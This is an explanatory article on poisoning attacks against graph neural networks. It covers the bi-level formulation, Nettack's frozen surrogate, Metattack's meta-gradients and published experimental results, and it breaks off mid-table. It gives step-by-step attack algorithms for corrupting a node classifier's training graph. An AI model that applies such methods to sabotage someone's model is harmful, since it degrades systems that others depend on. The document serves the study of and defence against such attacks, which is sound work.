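# How graph poisoning attacks handle retraining: fixed surrogates, meta-gradients and closed-form reformulations

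## What is a graph poisoning attack, and why is it a nested problem?

In a graph poisoning attack, an attacker changes a graph before someone trains a machine-learning model on it, so that the trained model makes more mistakes. The attacker might add a few fake friendships to a social network or remove some links from a citation network. Because the attacker changes only the graph, they must predict how a model will turn out after training on the altered version. That prediction is the hard part, and the main attack methods differ in how they make it.

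### Node classification and the graph convolutional network

Most research on these attacks concerns node classification, in which a few nodes of a single graph have known labels and the task is to predict the rest. In the Cora citation network, a standard test case, the nodes are documents, the edges are citation links and the labels are seven document classes. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled documents per class, about 5% of Cora's 2,708 nodes. On the larger Pubmed network, 20 per class was only 0.3% of the nodes.

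Two matrices describe such a graph. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each of the N nodes, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row of numbers per node. If the node is a document, the numbers record which words it contains.

The usual target is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling introduced in the same paper. Each layer of a GCN averages a node's features with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, and sets negative values to zero (a nonlinearity called ReLU), as Wu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019). After two layers, a node's prediction depends on everything within two steps of it in the graph.

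The averaging uses the normalised adjacency matrix

Â = D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2).

Adding the identity matrix I links every node to itself, and D̃ is the diagonal matrix of the resulting link counts d̃. For two linked nodes u and v the entry of Â is 1/√(d̃_u d̃_v), so a neighbour with many links of its own counts for less. The whole two-layer network is

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W₀) W₁),

where W₀ and W₁ are the weights and the softmax turns each node's scores into class probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, summed over the labelled nodes. Unlabelled nodes take part all the same, because the averaging mixes their features into those of their labelled neighbours.

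Without the ReLU, the two averaging steps combine into Â² and the two weight matrices into a single W, giving a linearised GCN with scores Â²XW. Wu and colleagues conjectured that most of a GCN's benefit comes from the averaging, and their linear version reached comparable accuracy on citation and social networks. Training it amounts to logistic regression on the smoothed features Â²X. This is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The linear model is also attractive to an attacker because the graph enters only through Â². Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, used it as their surrogate model, the attacker's stand-in for the victim model that somebody will later train on the poisoned graph.

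### Why poisoning is the natural threat

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after training, while the weights stay fixed. Evasion is the more familiar threat for images and emails, but node classification is usually transductive, meaning that the test nodes, with their features and edges, are already in the graph during training and only their labels are missing. In an inductive setting, new nodes arrive after training. Zügner and colleagues argue that evasion is unrealistic in the transductive case because anyone who wants predictions for a changed graph will train on that graph.

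Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, give a different reason to distrust transductive evasion. If the defender has the clean graph at training time and the attacker alters it only afterwards, the defender can store the clean copy and use it for every prediction. This trivial solution gives perfect robustness without losing accuracy. In their experiments, one flexible network came close to it. The network was trained on attacked versions of Cora with labels predicted from the clean graph, and its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe changes because it had in effect memorised those labels. The victim of a poisoning attack can't use this defence, because they never had a clean copy. Gosch and colleagues themselves conclude that evasion should be studied in the inductive setting, and their argument does not show that it is harmless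 there.

*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) compares the strength of poisoning and evasion attacks on a GCN when the attacker may change 5% of the edges. Both reduce accuracy to zero when the attacker targets very few test nodes. As the number of targeted nodes grows, evasion becomes considerably harder, while poisoning loses less of its effectiveness. The difference is clearest on Pubmed, where labelled nodes are scarcest. A proposed explanation is that poisoning can also block the flow of label information through the graph during training. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) also treats poisoning as the more damaging threat, and edge changes as more effective than feature changes, but it takes both judgements from earlier work.

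### The bi-level problem

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, write the poisoning attacker's task in two lines:

minimise L_atk(f_θ*(Ĝ)) over all graphs Ĝ in Φ(G),

where θ* minimises L_train(f_θ(Ĝ)) over θ.

Here G = (A, X) is the clean graph, Ĝ is the poisoned graph, and f_θ is a model with weights θ. (The hat on Â marks normalisation, not poisoning.) The lower line is ordinary training on the poisoned graph, which produces the weights θ*. The upper line is the attacker's choice of graph, where L_atk is a loss that falls as the trained model gets worse, such as a classification loss with its sign reversed. Because the attacker's objective depends on the solution of the training problem, this is a bi-level problem, with training as the inner problem and the attack as the outer one.

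Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* that one formula covers both poisoning and evasion attacks. If the clean graph G replaces Ĝ in the lower line, the problem becomes evasion. θ* is then a constant, so the attacker trains only once and the problem is no longer nested.

The choice of L_atk depends on the attacker's goal. A targeted attack aims at one node or a small set, and Zügner and colleagues use the gap in log-probability between the most probable wrong class and the class the node had before the attack. An untargeted attack tries to lower accuracy across all the test nodes. Since the attacker cannot see the test labels, Zügner and Günnemann use either the loss on the labelled training nodes or the loss on the unlabelled nodes against labels that the surrogate predicts (self-training labels).

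Φ(G) is the set of graphs the attacker may produce. Its main limit is the budget Δ, the maximum number of changes, which in most of this literature are edge additions or deletions. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) instead sets a budget of k altered training labels. It also reverses the nesting, making the defender's training the outer problem and the attacker's choice of labels the inner one. Zügner and colleagues add a constraint on the degree distribution (how many nodes have one neighbour, two, and so on), accepting only graphs whose degree distribution a strict statistical test cannot distinguish from the original's. A budget for the whole graph can still allow large local changes. The average node in the Cora-ML citation network has 5.68 neighbours, and Gosch and colleagues object that a budget of several hundred changes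 lets an attacker rewire many neighbourhoods completely.

The attacker usually knows the graph, the features and the training labels, but not the victim's architecture or weights, so the attacker's f_θ is a surrogate for the victim. An attack can fail because the attacker misjudges how the surrogate would retrain, or because the victim behaves differently from the surrogate. θ* also may not be unique, since a GCN with a ReLU can reach different weights from different random starts. Zügner and Günnemann trained each victim ten times per attack to average over this variation.

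Changing one edge affects a prediction in two ways. The direct effect is the change in the prediction while the model's weights stay fixed. For example, if a node and its three neighbours each have three neighbours, every link count d̃ is 4, and the node and its neighbours each enter the average with weight 0.25. Adding an edge to another node that also had three neighbours brings that node in with weight 0.20 and lowers the weight of each old neighbour to about 0.22. If the new neighbour belongs to another class, the averaged features move towards that class.

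The indirect effect comes from retraining. The edge also changes the averaged features of nearby labelled nodes, so training produces different weights, which the model uses to make predictions for every node in the graph. In a two-layer GCN, an edge whose ends are both more than two steps from a test node has no direct effect on that node's prediction, but it can still change the prediction through the weights if one of its ends is within two steps of a labelled node.

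Unusually, changing a graph can affect a model's predictions both through the weights learned in training and directly through the input at prediction time, because the same graph is used for both. A doctored email in a spam filter's training set, by contrast, normally affects the classification of a test email only through the weights. An attacker who changes a graph can therefore ignore retraining altogether and still optimise the direct effect on predictions.

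### Why the attacker cannot try every graph

Training the surrogate on every permitted graph and keeping the graph that harms it most is infeasible, because there are too many graphs. Zügner and Günnemann put the number of possible attacks on the order of N^(2Δ), where N² is the number of entries in the adjacency matrix and Δ is the number of changes. Their version of Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. Counting each pair of nodes once gives about 3.9 million possible single changes. At one second per training run, an exhaustive search would take about 46 days for the best single change and about 250,000 years for the best two. A budget of 5% of the edges allows 399 changes, and the number of ways to choose them has more than 1,700 digits. The degree constraint rules out some of these graphs, but far too few to make the search feasible.

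Large optimisation problems are usually solved by following a gradient in small steps, which avoids checking every option. An attacker can't do this directly on a graph because each edge is either present or absent. The common remedy is a relaxation, in which the attacker treats the entries of A as real numbers so that derivatives exist, uses the derivatives to rank the possible changes, and then flips whole edges. The ranking is only an estimate, because a derivative describes an infinitesimal change and a flip moves an entry between 0 and 1. The relaxed problem is also still nested, because the derivative of L_atk has to account for how θ* changes with A.

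### Nested attacks before graphs

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, had already formulated training-set attacks on non-graph data as a general bi-level problem. They replaced the inner problem with its optimality conditions, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. In the simplest case, these conditions require the gradient of the training loss to be zero at the trained weights. Differentiating this equation gives the change in the weights for a small change in the data, without simulating training. The method requires a convex learner and data that can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts; Mei and Zhu left discrete changes for later work.

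One of their examples removes the inner problem entirely. They took 101 years of records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year. Least-squares regression fits a falling line to these records, and they looked for the smallest change that would hide the decline. Because least squares has an explicit formula for the fitted slope, that formula can replace the inner problem, and the best attack can be worked out with pen and paper.

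Neural networks do not fit this scheme well. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that, for a model with p weights, the KKT route involves inverting a p × p matrix. This takes time that grows with p³ and memory that grows with p², and the gradient is reliable only if training has converged very precisely. Instead of training to the optimum, they ran a fixed number T of gradient-descent steps and differentiated back through them, recomputing the earlier weights in reverse order to avoid storing them. Between 60 and 200 steps were enough in their experiments. When the attacker controlled 15% of a spam filter's training data, the error of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. Zügner and Günnemann later noted that the method had little success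 against deep networks.

Neither technique carries over to graphs unchanged. Zügner and colleagues rejected the KKT route in 2018 because edges are discrete and a GCN has many weights. Graph attacks have dealt with the inner problem in three ways. Nettack, Zügner and colleagues' own attack, trains a linearised GCN once on the clean graph and keeps its weights fixed while selecting changes. Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, simulates the surrogate's training and differentiates through it to obtain a meta-gradient, the derivative of the attacker's loss after training with respect to the graph. Closed-form reformulations use a surrogate such as ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), where a formula gives the trained weights, so only the outer problem remains.

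## How does a fixed surrogate avoid retraining?

Zügner and colleagues first write Nettack's attack on a single target node as a full bi-level problem. They then solve an easier problem in which the surrogate keeps its clean-graph weights, a simplification they explain in a 2019 summary. Retraining happens only afterwards, when they train victim models on the finished graph and count the mistakes. In effect, they design an evasion attack on the surrogate and then test it as a poisoning attack.

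### The algorithm

The attacker picks a target node t, a set of attacker nodes whose edges and features they can change, and a budget Δ. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Train the linearised GCN on the clean graph and freeze its weights W.
2. List every edge change and feature change that the constraints allow.
3. For each one, compute the surrogate's score for t as if that change had been made.
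4. Make the change with the highest score.
5. Go back to step 2 with the changed graph, and stop when the budget is spent.

The score, which Zügner and colleagues call the surrogate loss, is

L_s = max over c ≠ c_old of [Â²XW]_(t,c) − [Â²XW]_(t,c_old),

where c_old is the class of t before the attack. This gap is negative while the surrogate still puts t in its original class and positive once another class is ahead. The softmax drops out because it subtracts the same number from all of a node's log-probabilities, so their differences stay the same.

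The search is greedy. Each round finds the best single change given the changes already made, so the search can miss two changes that work only in combination. The attack updates the graph after every round but keeps W fixed.

The constraints in step 2 keep the changes inconspicuous. For edges, the attacker compares the degree distributions before and after with a likelihood-ratio test and accepts a change only if the test statistic stays below about 0.004. This threshold is so strict that it would reject 95% of pairs of samples drawn from the same distribution. (Zügner and colleagues later corrected a sign error in the test's formula, in both the paper and the code.) For features, the attacker may add a word to a document only if it tends to occur alongside the words already there. With this rule, the words Nettack most often added to neural-network papers included "probabilistic" and "bayesian",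 whereas without it they included "efforts" and "david".

### Why linearity makes scoring cheap

With W frozen, C = XW is a constant table with one row of class scores per node. The scores of the target node t are row t of Â² multiplied by C. Changing an edge can alter many rows of Â², but only row t affects the target's scores, and its entries are zero for every node more than two steps from t.

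Each entry of that row has a simple form:

[Â²]_(t,u) = (1/√(d̃_t d̃_u)) × Σ_k 1/d̃_k.

The sum runs over every node k on a two-step route from t to u, where each node counts as its own neighbour. Adding or removing an edge between m and n changes only the link counts of m and n and the routes that pass through those two nodes. Zügner and colleagues can therefore update each entry in constant time, without multiplying the matrices again.

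In a small example, six documents form two separate triangles. The target t and documents a and b belong to class 1, and p, q and r belong to class 2. Every document has two neighbours, so every d̃ is 3. Suppose the frozen weights give each class-1 document a gap (class-2 score minus class-1 score) of −2 and each class-2 document a gap of +2. Row t of Â² is 1/3 for t, a and b, and 0 for the rest, so the target's score is −2.

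Now add an edge between t and p, which raises d̃_t and d̃_p to 4. There are two routes from t to p, one with t as the middle node and one with p, so the new entry for p is (1/4 + 1/4)/√(4 × 4) = 0.125. The whole row changes like this:

| Document | Gap | Entry in row t, before | Entry in row t, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | −2 | 0.333 | 0.292 |
| a | −2 | 0.333 | 0.265 |
| b | −2 | 0.333 | 0.265 |
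| p | +2 | 0 | 0.125 |
| q | +2 | 0 | 0.072 |
| r | +2 | 0 | 0.072 |

Multiplying each entry by its gap and adding the products gives a new score of −1.10. Removing the edge between t and a would give only −1.85, so adding an edge is the better first move. If the attacker may change four edges at t, with no other constraints, the greedy search next links t to q (score −0.56), then cuts t's edge to a (−0.08) and its edge to b (+0.74). After the fourth change, the surrogate assigns t to class 2.

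The formula also favours new neighbours with few links, because a large d̃_u shrinks the entry for u. *DeepInsight* (2021), a study of detecting attacked nodes, notes that Nettack does tend to connect the target to low-degree nodes.

These edge scores are exact for the surrogate, whereas a gradient would only estimate them. Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the actual changes in the loss and found that the two often didn't match, sometimes differing in sign.

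Feature changes are easier still. As long as the leading wrong class c stays the same, the score is linear in X, so adding word i to node u changes it by exactly

[Â²]_(t,u) × (W_(i,c) − W_(i,c_old)).

In the clean triangle, adding to t a word whose weights favour class 2 by 1.5 would raise the score by 0.5, less than the 0.90 gained from the first edge. An edge brings in all the features of another node, while a word changes only one feature. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, likewise found that edge changes were more effective with every attack they tried, and that feature changes alone generally failed to change the target's class.

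### The 2018 experiments

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on two citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs joined by 16,714 links. They labelled 20% of the nodes, using half of these for training and half to decide when to stop training. They chose 40 targets from the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, taking the 10 with the largest margin, the 10 with the smallest and 20 at random. They repeated this for five random splits of the data.

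The budget was the target's degree plus two. That is generous for an attacker with access to the target's own edges, since it is enough to cut all of them and add two new ones, as in the example above. In a direct attack, the target was the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker could instead change only five nodes picked at random from the target's neighbourhood. (This distinction concerns which nodes the attacker can change. Both kinds of attack can have direct and indirect effects.)

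The team compared the attack with two simpler ones. One followed the gradient of a trained model, and the other added random edges from the target to nodes of other classes. The team trained three victim models: the GCN; a Column Network, which also combines information from neighbours; and DeepWalk, which ignores node features and learns a vector for each node from random walks on the graph. They retrained these models ten times per attack.

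The table gives the share of targets that each victim still classified correctly after retraining, as Zügner and colleagues reported it in 2018.

| Network | Victim | Clean graph | Nettack, direct | Gradient, direct | Random edges, direct | Nettack, influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Cora-ML | Column Network | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
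| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Citeseer | Column Network | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| PolBlogs | Column Network | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

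The clean figures come from the conference poster because the paper swaps the Column Network and DeepWalk values in that row. In their 2019 summary, Zügner and colleagues revised several values slightly and raised the Column Network's accuracy on clean PolBlogs from 0.63 to 0.82. With the revised value, the influencer attack has a clear effect on that model, whereas it had almost none with the earlier value.

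Every number in the table comes from a retrained victim. Zügner and colleagues also compared frozen and retrained victims, using a GCN on Cora, but published the result only as a plot with one dot per target. After a direct attack, the retrained GCN misclassified almost every target, just as the frozen one did. They concluded that the surrogate's loss approximates the real model's loss after retraining well enough. The influencer attack was weaker than the direct one in both settings but still did some damage. The plot has no printed values, so it doesn't give the share of influencer attacks that retraining undid.

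In an independent check, Wu, Wang and colleagues also chose 40 targets by prediction score and retrained the GCN after each attack. After a direct Nettack attack, the retrained GCN correctly classified 2.5% of the targets, or one in 40, on both Cora-ML and Citeseer.

Nettack transferred less well to some other models. Column Networks kept more of their accuracy than GCNs in every case. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) compared Nettack with a new attack by the false negative rate, the share of positive nodes that a classifier misses. Nettack was the stronger attack on a GCN, but it never raised the rate above 0.33 on four methods that classify nodes by spreading label information along edges. Against LINE, which learns node vectors, Nettack reached 0.58 and the new attack reached 0.85.

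High-degree nodes were only slightly harder to attack. The GCN still correctly classified 0.3% of attacked targets with one to five neighbours and 5% of those with more than 100. The attack's budget grew with the target's degree, so these results do not show that a few edges are enough to fool the model about a well-connected node.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from small graphs and undefended models, and half of the targets were deliberately extreme cases. The method has lasted longer. Its general approach is to train a surrogate locally, find changes that fool it, and use them against another model, which *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) describes as common practice. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) still includes Nettack among the attacks it covers.

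### Why a direct attack survives retraining

A graph designed to fool a model with one set of weights may not fool it after retraining. In their conference talk, Zügner and colleagues warned that retraining "can restore the predictions", but there are two reasons to expect that it usually won't when the attack directly targets one node.

First, the weights W should barely change. Training fits W to the labelled nodes, and a few changed edges around t affect only the labelled nodes within two steps of a change. Cora-ML has about 281 training nodes, and most are far from any given target, so they keep W close to its old value. The target itself has no label in training, so a wrong prediction for it does not increase the loss that retraining minimizes.

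The second is that the direct effect is large. With a budget of t's degree plus two, the attacker can replace most of what the GCN averages to classify t, and a small shift in W is unlikely to reverse that. In an example from Wu, Wang and colleagues, node 200 in Cora-ML had three neighbours. Nettack cut its edge to a node with similar features and linked it to two nodes that shared no features with it. It changed no features, although it was allowed to.

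Another of their experiments shows what retraining would need to undo such an attack. They used Nettack to attack the Cora-ML node that a GCN had correctly classified with the highest score. After retraining, the GCN misclassified the node with 0.998 confidence. They then trained a version on the same poisoned graph that could also adjust the weight of each edge. It classified the node correctly with 0.912 confidence and gave low weights to most of the edges between dissimilar nodes. An ordinary GCN cannot do this because it applies the same W to all nodes and has no trainable weight for each edge. The experiment covered only one node, but it suggests that the attack survived retraining because of how the GCN averages neighbours, not because Nettack had predicted the retrained GCN's weights well.

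The limited-knowledge experiments also suggest that a direct attack doesn't depend much on getting the surrogate's weights W exactly right. Zügner and colleagues gave the attacker only the part of Cora nearest the target and trained the surrogate on that part alone. They then applied the attacker's changes to the full graph and trained the GCN on it. A direct attack still did significant damage when the attacker saw just 10% of the graph, even though a surrogate trained on so little data is unlikely to have the same weights as one trained on everything. The influencer attack needed 75% of the graph and more changes. Direct attacks also reduced DeepWalk's accuracy to between 0.01 and 0.06, although DeepWalk has no counterpart to W.

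If an attack's success depends on the size of the direct effect, influencer attacks should do worse than direct ones, because their changes reach the target only through other nodes. In the six-document example, adding an edge between t and p raises the target's score from −2 to −1.10, whereas adding one between a and p instead raises it only to −1.61. Influencer attacks also did worse in the experiments on Cora-ML, where the GCN still classified 67% of targets correctly after an influencer attack, compared with 1% after a direct one. In all nine combinations of network and victim, even random edges at the target did more damage than carefully chosen changes to its neighbours.

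This supports the explanation but does not settle it. Influencer attacks were already weaker against the frozen GCN, so the difference between 1% and 67% combines a smaller direct effect with whatever retraining repaired. The small budget also matters. *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) repeatedly changed the features of a single node near the target. All the attacks eventually succeeded when that node was two steps away, and about 50 changes were enough for all of them to succeed when it was one step away. Under Nettack's rule, a typical Cora-ML target with five or six neighbours would have a budget of only seven or eight changes.

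### Targeted and global attacks

Nettack's success rates come from attacking one target at a time, so an accuracy of 0.01 means that nearly all of these separate attacks succeeded, each with its own budget, not that a single poisoned graph cut the GCN's overall accuracy to 1%. Global (untargeted) attacks aim to reduce overall accuracy. Zügner and Günnemann presented theirs in 2019 as the first global attack on deep node classification models at training time.

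A global attacker can make far fewer changes per node. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the edges allows about one change for every seven nodes. That is too few to replace most nodes' neighbourhoods, so the attacker has to look for changes that each affect many predictions. Changes that alter the model's weights are an obvious choice, since every prediction depends on those weights.

Frozen scores do not capture this route. In the six-document example, removing the edge between q and r leaves the target's score at −2. Nettack would therefore give the change no value, even if q or r had a label and retraining would shift the prediction for t. This omission matters little for a direct attack on one node, because much stronger changes are available at the target itself, but it could make a global attack miss some of the most useful changes.

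Attackers can still have some success without modelling retraining. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) concentrates on a selected set of nodes and has no special design for poisoning, so it reuses graphs built for evasion. It reports that the attack also outperforms its competitors when the victim trains on these graphs. How much a global attacker gains by predicting how the weights will change is therefore an empirical question.

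## How does a meta-gradient attack differentiate through training?

Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019, estimates how a change to the graph alters the trained weights, an effect that Nettack's frozen scores leave out.

A meta-gradient attack treats the graph's adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting, such as the learning rate, chosen before training begins. Researchers already knew how to tune hyperparameters by gradient. They train the model, measure its error on held-out data, and calculate how that error would have changed if the setting had been slightly different. An attacker uses the same calculation to find changes to the adjacency matrix that raise the error instead of lowering it.

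The same calculation can also help repair a training set. In *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017) corrupted the labels of half of 5,000 training images of handwritten digits. They gave each image its own weight in the training loss, treated the weights as hyperparameters, and used the gradient to find and discard mislabelled images.

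### The derivative of a training run

Gradient descent with step size α changes the surrogate's weights θ like this:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α ∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A).

The graph A affects every training step through the loss. To find its total influence, the attacker writes training as T explicit steps and differentiates through all of them, which is called unrolling.

Let Z_t be the derivative of θ_t with respect to the entries of A. The initial weights are random and don't depend on the graph, so Z_0 = 0. Differentiating both sides of the update gives

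Z_(t+1) = (I − αH_t) Z_t − αM_t.

H_t is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L_train with respect to the weights. M_t contains the mixed second derivatives, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the graph. Second derivatives appear because each training step uses a first derivative, which the attacker then differentiates. The term −αM_t is the graph's influence on the current step, and (I − αH_t)Z_t carries forward the graph's influence on earlier steps.

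If L is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, the meta-gradient after T steps is

∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T) Z_T.

The first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect, which a first-order approximation leaves out.

A one-weight surrogate is enough to show the recursion on the six documents from the Nettack example. Documents t, a and b have the feature −1, and p, q and r have the feature +1. A document's gap (class-2 score minus class-1 score) is the weight w times its smoothed feature. Only a and q have training labels. Training starts from w = 0 and takes two gradient steps, with a step size of 1, to lower their summed cross-entropy. On the clean graph, the smoothed feature z of document q is 1, and w goes from 0 to 1 and then to 1.538, so the target's gap is −1.538.

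After the first step, the derivative of w with respect to z is 0.5. The second step shrinks this to 0.3034 and adds 0.0723, for a total of 0.3757. If the entry for the edge between q and r could vary continuously, each unit of change in it would change z by 1/18 and therefore w by about 0.021. The meta-gradient therefore predicts that removing the edge will raise the target's gap by 0.021.

Retraining without the edge gives w = 1.507, which raises the gap by 0.030. The predicted change has the right sign but is about two-thirds the size of the actual change, because a derivative only approximates the effect of removing a whole edge.

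### Working backwards through the run

The example carries the derivative forward alongside training, which is impractical for a whole graph. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million node pairs, and a surrogate with 16 hidden units has about 46,000 weights, so Z_t would contain roughly 180 billion numbers.

Metattack gets the same answer by backpropagation. After the last training step, it computes δ_T = ∂L/∂θ_T, which has only one entry per weight. It then goes back through the run, using

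δ_t = δ_(t+1) (I − αH_t),

and at each step adds −αδ_(t+1)M_t to a running total that starts at ∂L/∂A. When it reaches the initial weights, the total is the meta-gradient. In the small example, the backward pass finds the 0.0723 from the second step first and then adds the 0.3034 from the first. Software can compute products such as δH directly, without ever building the Hessian.

Franceschi and colleagues show that the forward method can discard old weights as it goes, but its running time grows with the number of hyperparameters. The backward method needs the weights from every step, but its running time is proportional to that of the training run and doesn't depend on the number of hyperparameters. With millions of possible edges as hyperparameters and a small surrogate, the backward method is clearly the better choice. Storing 100 sets of 46,000 weights takes only 4.6 million numbers.

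Metattack's inner training also uses momentum, so each step depends on a velocity, a decaying sum of past gradients. Franceschi and colleagues handle momentum by treating the weights and the velocity as a single state. This keeps the recursion in the same form but roughly doubles the size of the stored run.

All of this calculus predates 2019. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that it closely resembles training a recurrent neural network, where gradients also pass back through many repeated steps. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) differentiated through whole training runs with momentum to tune thousands of hyperparameters. It reversed the updates exactly instead of storing the run, which cut memory use by a factor of 200 when the momentum was 0.9. Muñoz-González and colleagues took their back-gradient technique from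 this line of work. Zügner and Günnemann's contribution was to apply the gradient to a graph, where there are far more hyperparameters and each one can only be 0 or 1.

### The attack loop

The version with self-training labels works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph and use it to predict a class for every unlabelled node. Keep these predictions as the self-training labels.
2. Give the surrogate fresh random weights.
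3. Train it on the current graph for T = 100 steps with momentum, using only the labelled nodes, and store every step.
4. Compute the attacker's loss with the final weights and backpropagate through the run, which gives a meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
5. Reverse the sign of the meta-gradient for pairs that already have an edge.
6. Add or remove the edge with the highest resulting score that the constraints allow.
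7. Go back to step 2, and stop when the budget is spent.

Step 5 is necessary because a positive meta-gradient means that the loss would rise if the entry increased. An absent edge can only go from 0 to 1, so it is worth adding if its meta-gradient is positive. An existing edge can only go from 1 to 0, so it is worth removing if its meta-gradient is negative. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) describes the rule as choosing the largest absolute meta-gradient, which is slightly too loose because it could select an existing edge with a large positive meta-gradient, and removing that edge should lower the loss.

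The constraints include Nettack's test on the degree distribution and a ban on removing a node's last edge. Zügner and Günnemann found that dropping the degree test on Citeseer made little difference to the damage, so they recommended always applying it.

DeepRobust, an open-source library that Jin and colleagues built alongside their survey, includes a widely used version of the attack. By default, this version trains for 100 steps with learning rate 0.1 and momentum 0.9. Its usage example turns off the degree test, so two studies that use the library may apply different constraints.

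Like Nettack, Metattack uses a linearised GCN as its surrogate, but it retrains the surrogate after each change to the graph and estimates how the next change would alter the retrained weights. Retraining alone would not provide that estimate, because an attacker could retrain the surrogate and still hold the new weights fixed while scoring the next edge.

Metattack scores edges less precisely than Nettack. Nettack's scores are exact for its frozen surrogate, whereas Metattack relies on a derivative, and each derivative comes from one training run with one random start. Both attacks search greedily.

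### Choosing a loss without the test labels

On their conference poster, Zügner and Günnemann write the outer problem as maximising the loss on the test nodes. Because the attacker lacks the test labels, they use one of two substitutes for that loss, which they call Meta-Train and Meta-Self.

Meta-Train raises the loss on the labelled nodes:

L_train = −Σ_(labelled i) log p_i(y_i).

Here p_i(y_i) is the trained surrogate's probability for the true class of node i. Meta-Train tries to raise the training loss because a model that cannot fit its training data will probably do badly on other nodes too. But this is the same loss that training lowers. A model can also fit its training nodes perfectly and still misclassify most of the others, and Meta-Train does not search for graphs that cause this.

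Meta-Self raises the loss on the unlabelled nodes, using the surrogate's own guesses ŷ_i as labels:

L_self = −Σ_(unlabelled i) log p_i(ŷ_i).

In both versions, the surrogate trains only on the true labels of the labelled nodes, and the guesses affect only the attacker's loss.

With 10% of Cora-ML labelled, Meta-Self's loss includes 2,529 nodes, compared with 281 for Meta-Train. But some of Meta-Self's guessed labels are wrong. A GCN misclassifies 16.6% of Cora-ML's unlabelled nodes on the clean graph, so a surrogate of similar accuracy would mislabel about 420. For those nodes, the attack pushes the prediction away from a wrong class, which might correct it.

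Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, criticise the self-training labels because each is a single class, which omits how uncertain the surrogate's prediction was. The attacker also computes the labels only once, on the clean graph, so they become less suitable as the graph changes. Retraining the labelling model on the poisoned graph would make it identical to the surrogate under attack, leaving no disagreement between the two for the attacker to increase. Peng and Xu instead use class probabilities as labels and update the labelling model with one small step per round.

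Removing these updates from the attack raised the GCN's accuracy by 1.1 to 4.4 percentage points across four networks. Replacing the attack's loss with a more conventional one raised accuracy by 4.8 to 9.8 points. Outdated labels therefore weaken an attack, but less than a poor choice of loss does.

In DeepRobust, the setting λ weights the Meta-Train and Meta-Self losses. It defaults to 0.5, an equal mixture, but the library's usage example sets it to 0, which gives pure Meta-Self. A study that reports only "Metattack" could therefore have used either setting.

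### The 2019 experiments

Zügner and Günnemann tested the attacks on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, with 10% of the nodes labelled. They repeated each attack on five random splits into labelled and unlabelled nodes. The victim models were again a GCN, a Column Network, and DeepWalk with a logistic regression classifier on its node vectors.

Their main baseline was DICE, short for "delete internally, connect externally". For each change, DICE chooses at random whether to add an edge between nodes of different classes or remove one between nodes of the same class. It uses the true labels of all the nodes, including the test nodes, so it has information that Metattack lacks. The team also ran Metattack with the true test labels instead of its guesses, as a reference that no real attacker could match.

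The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that each victim misclassified in 2019, after the attacker had changed 5% of the edges.

| Network | Victim | Clean graph | DICE | Meta-Train | Meta-Self | True test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 16.6 | 18.0 | 22.0 | 24.5 | 21.0 |
| Cora-ML | Column Network | 17.3 | 18.0 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 21.6 |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 20.3 | 22.8 | 26.1 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
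| Citeseer | GCN | 28.5 | 28.9 | 30.3 | 34.6 | 34.2 |
| Citeseer | Column Network | 28.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 32.9 |
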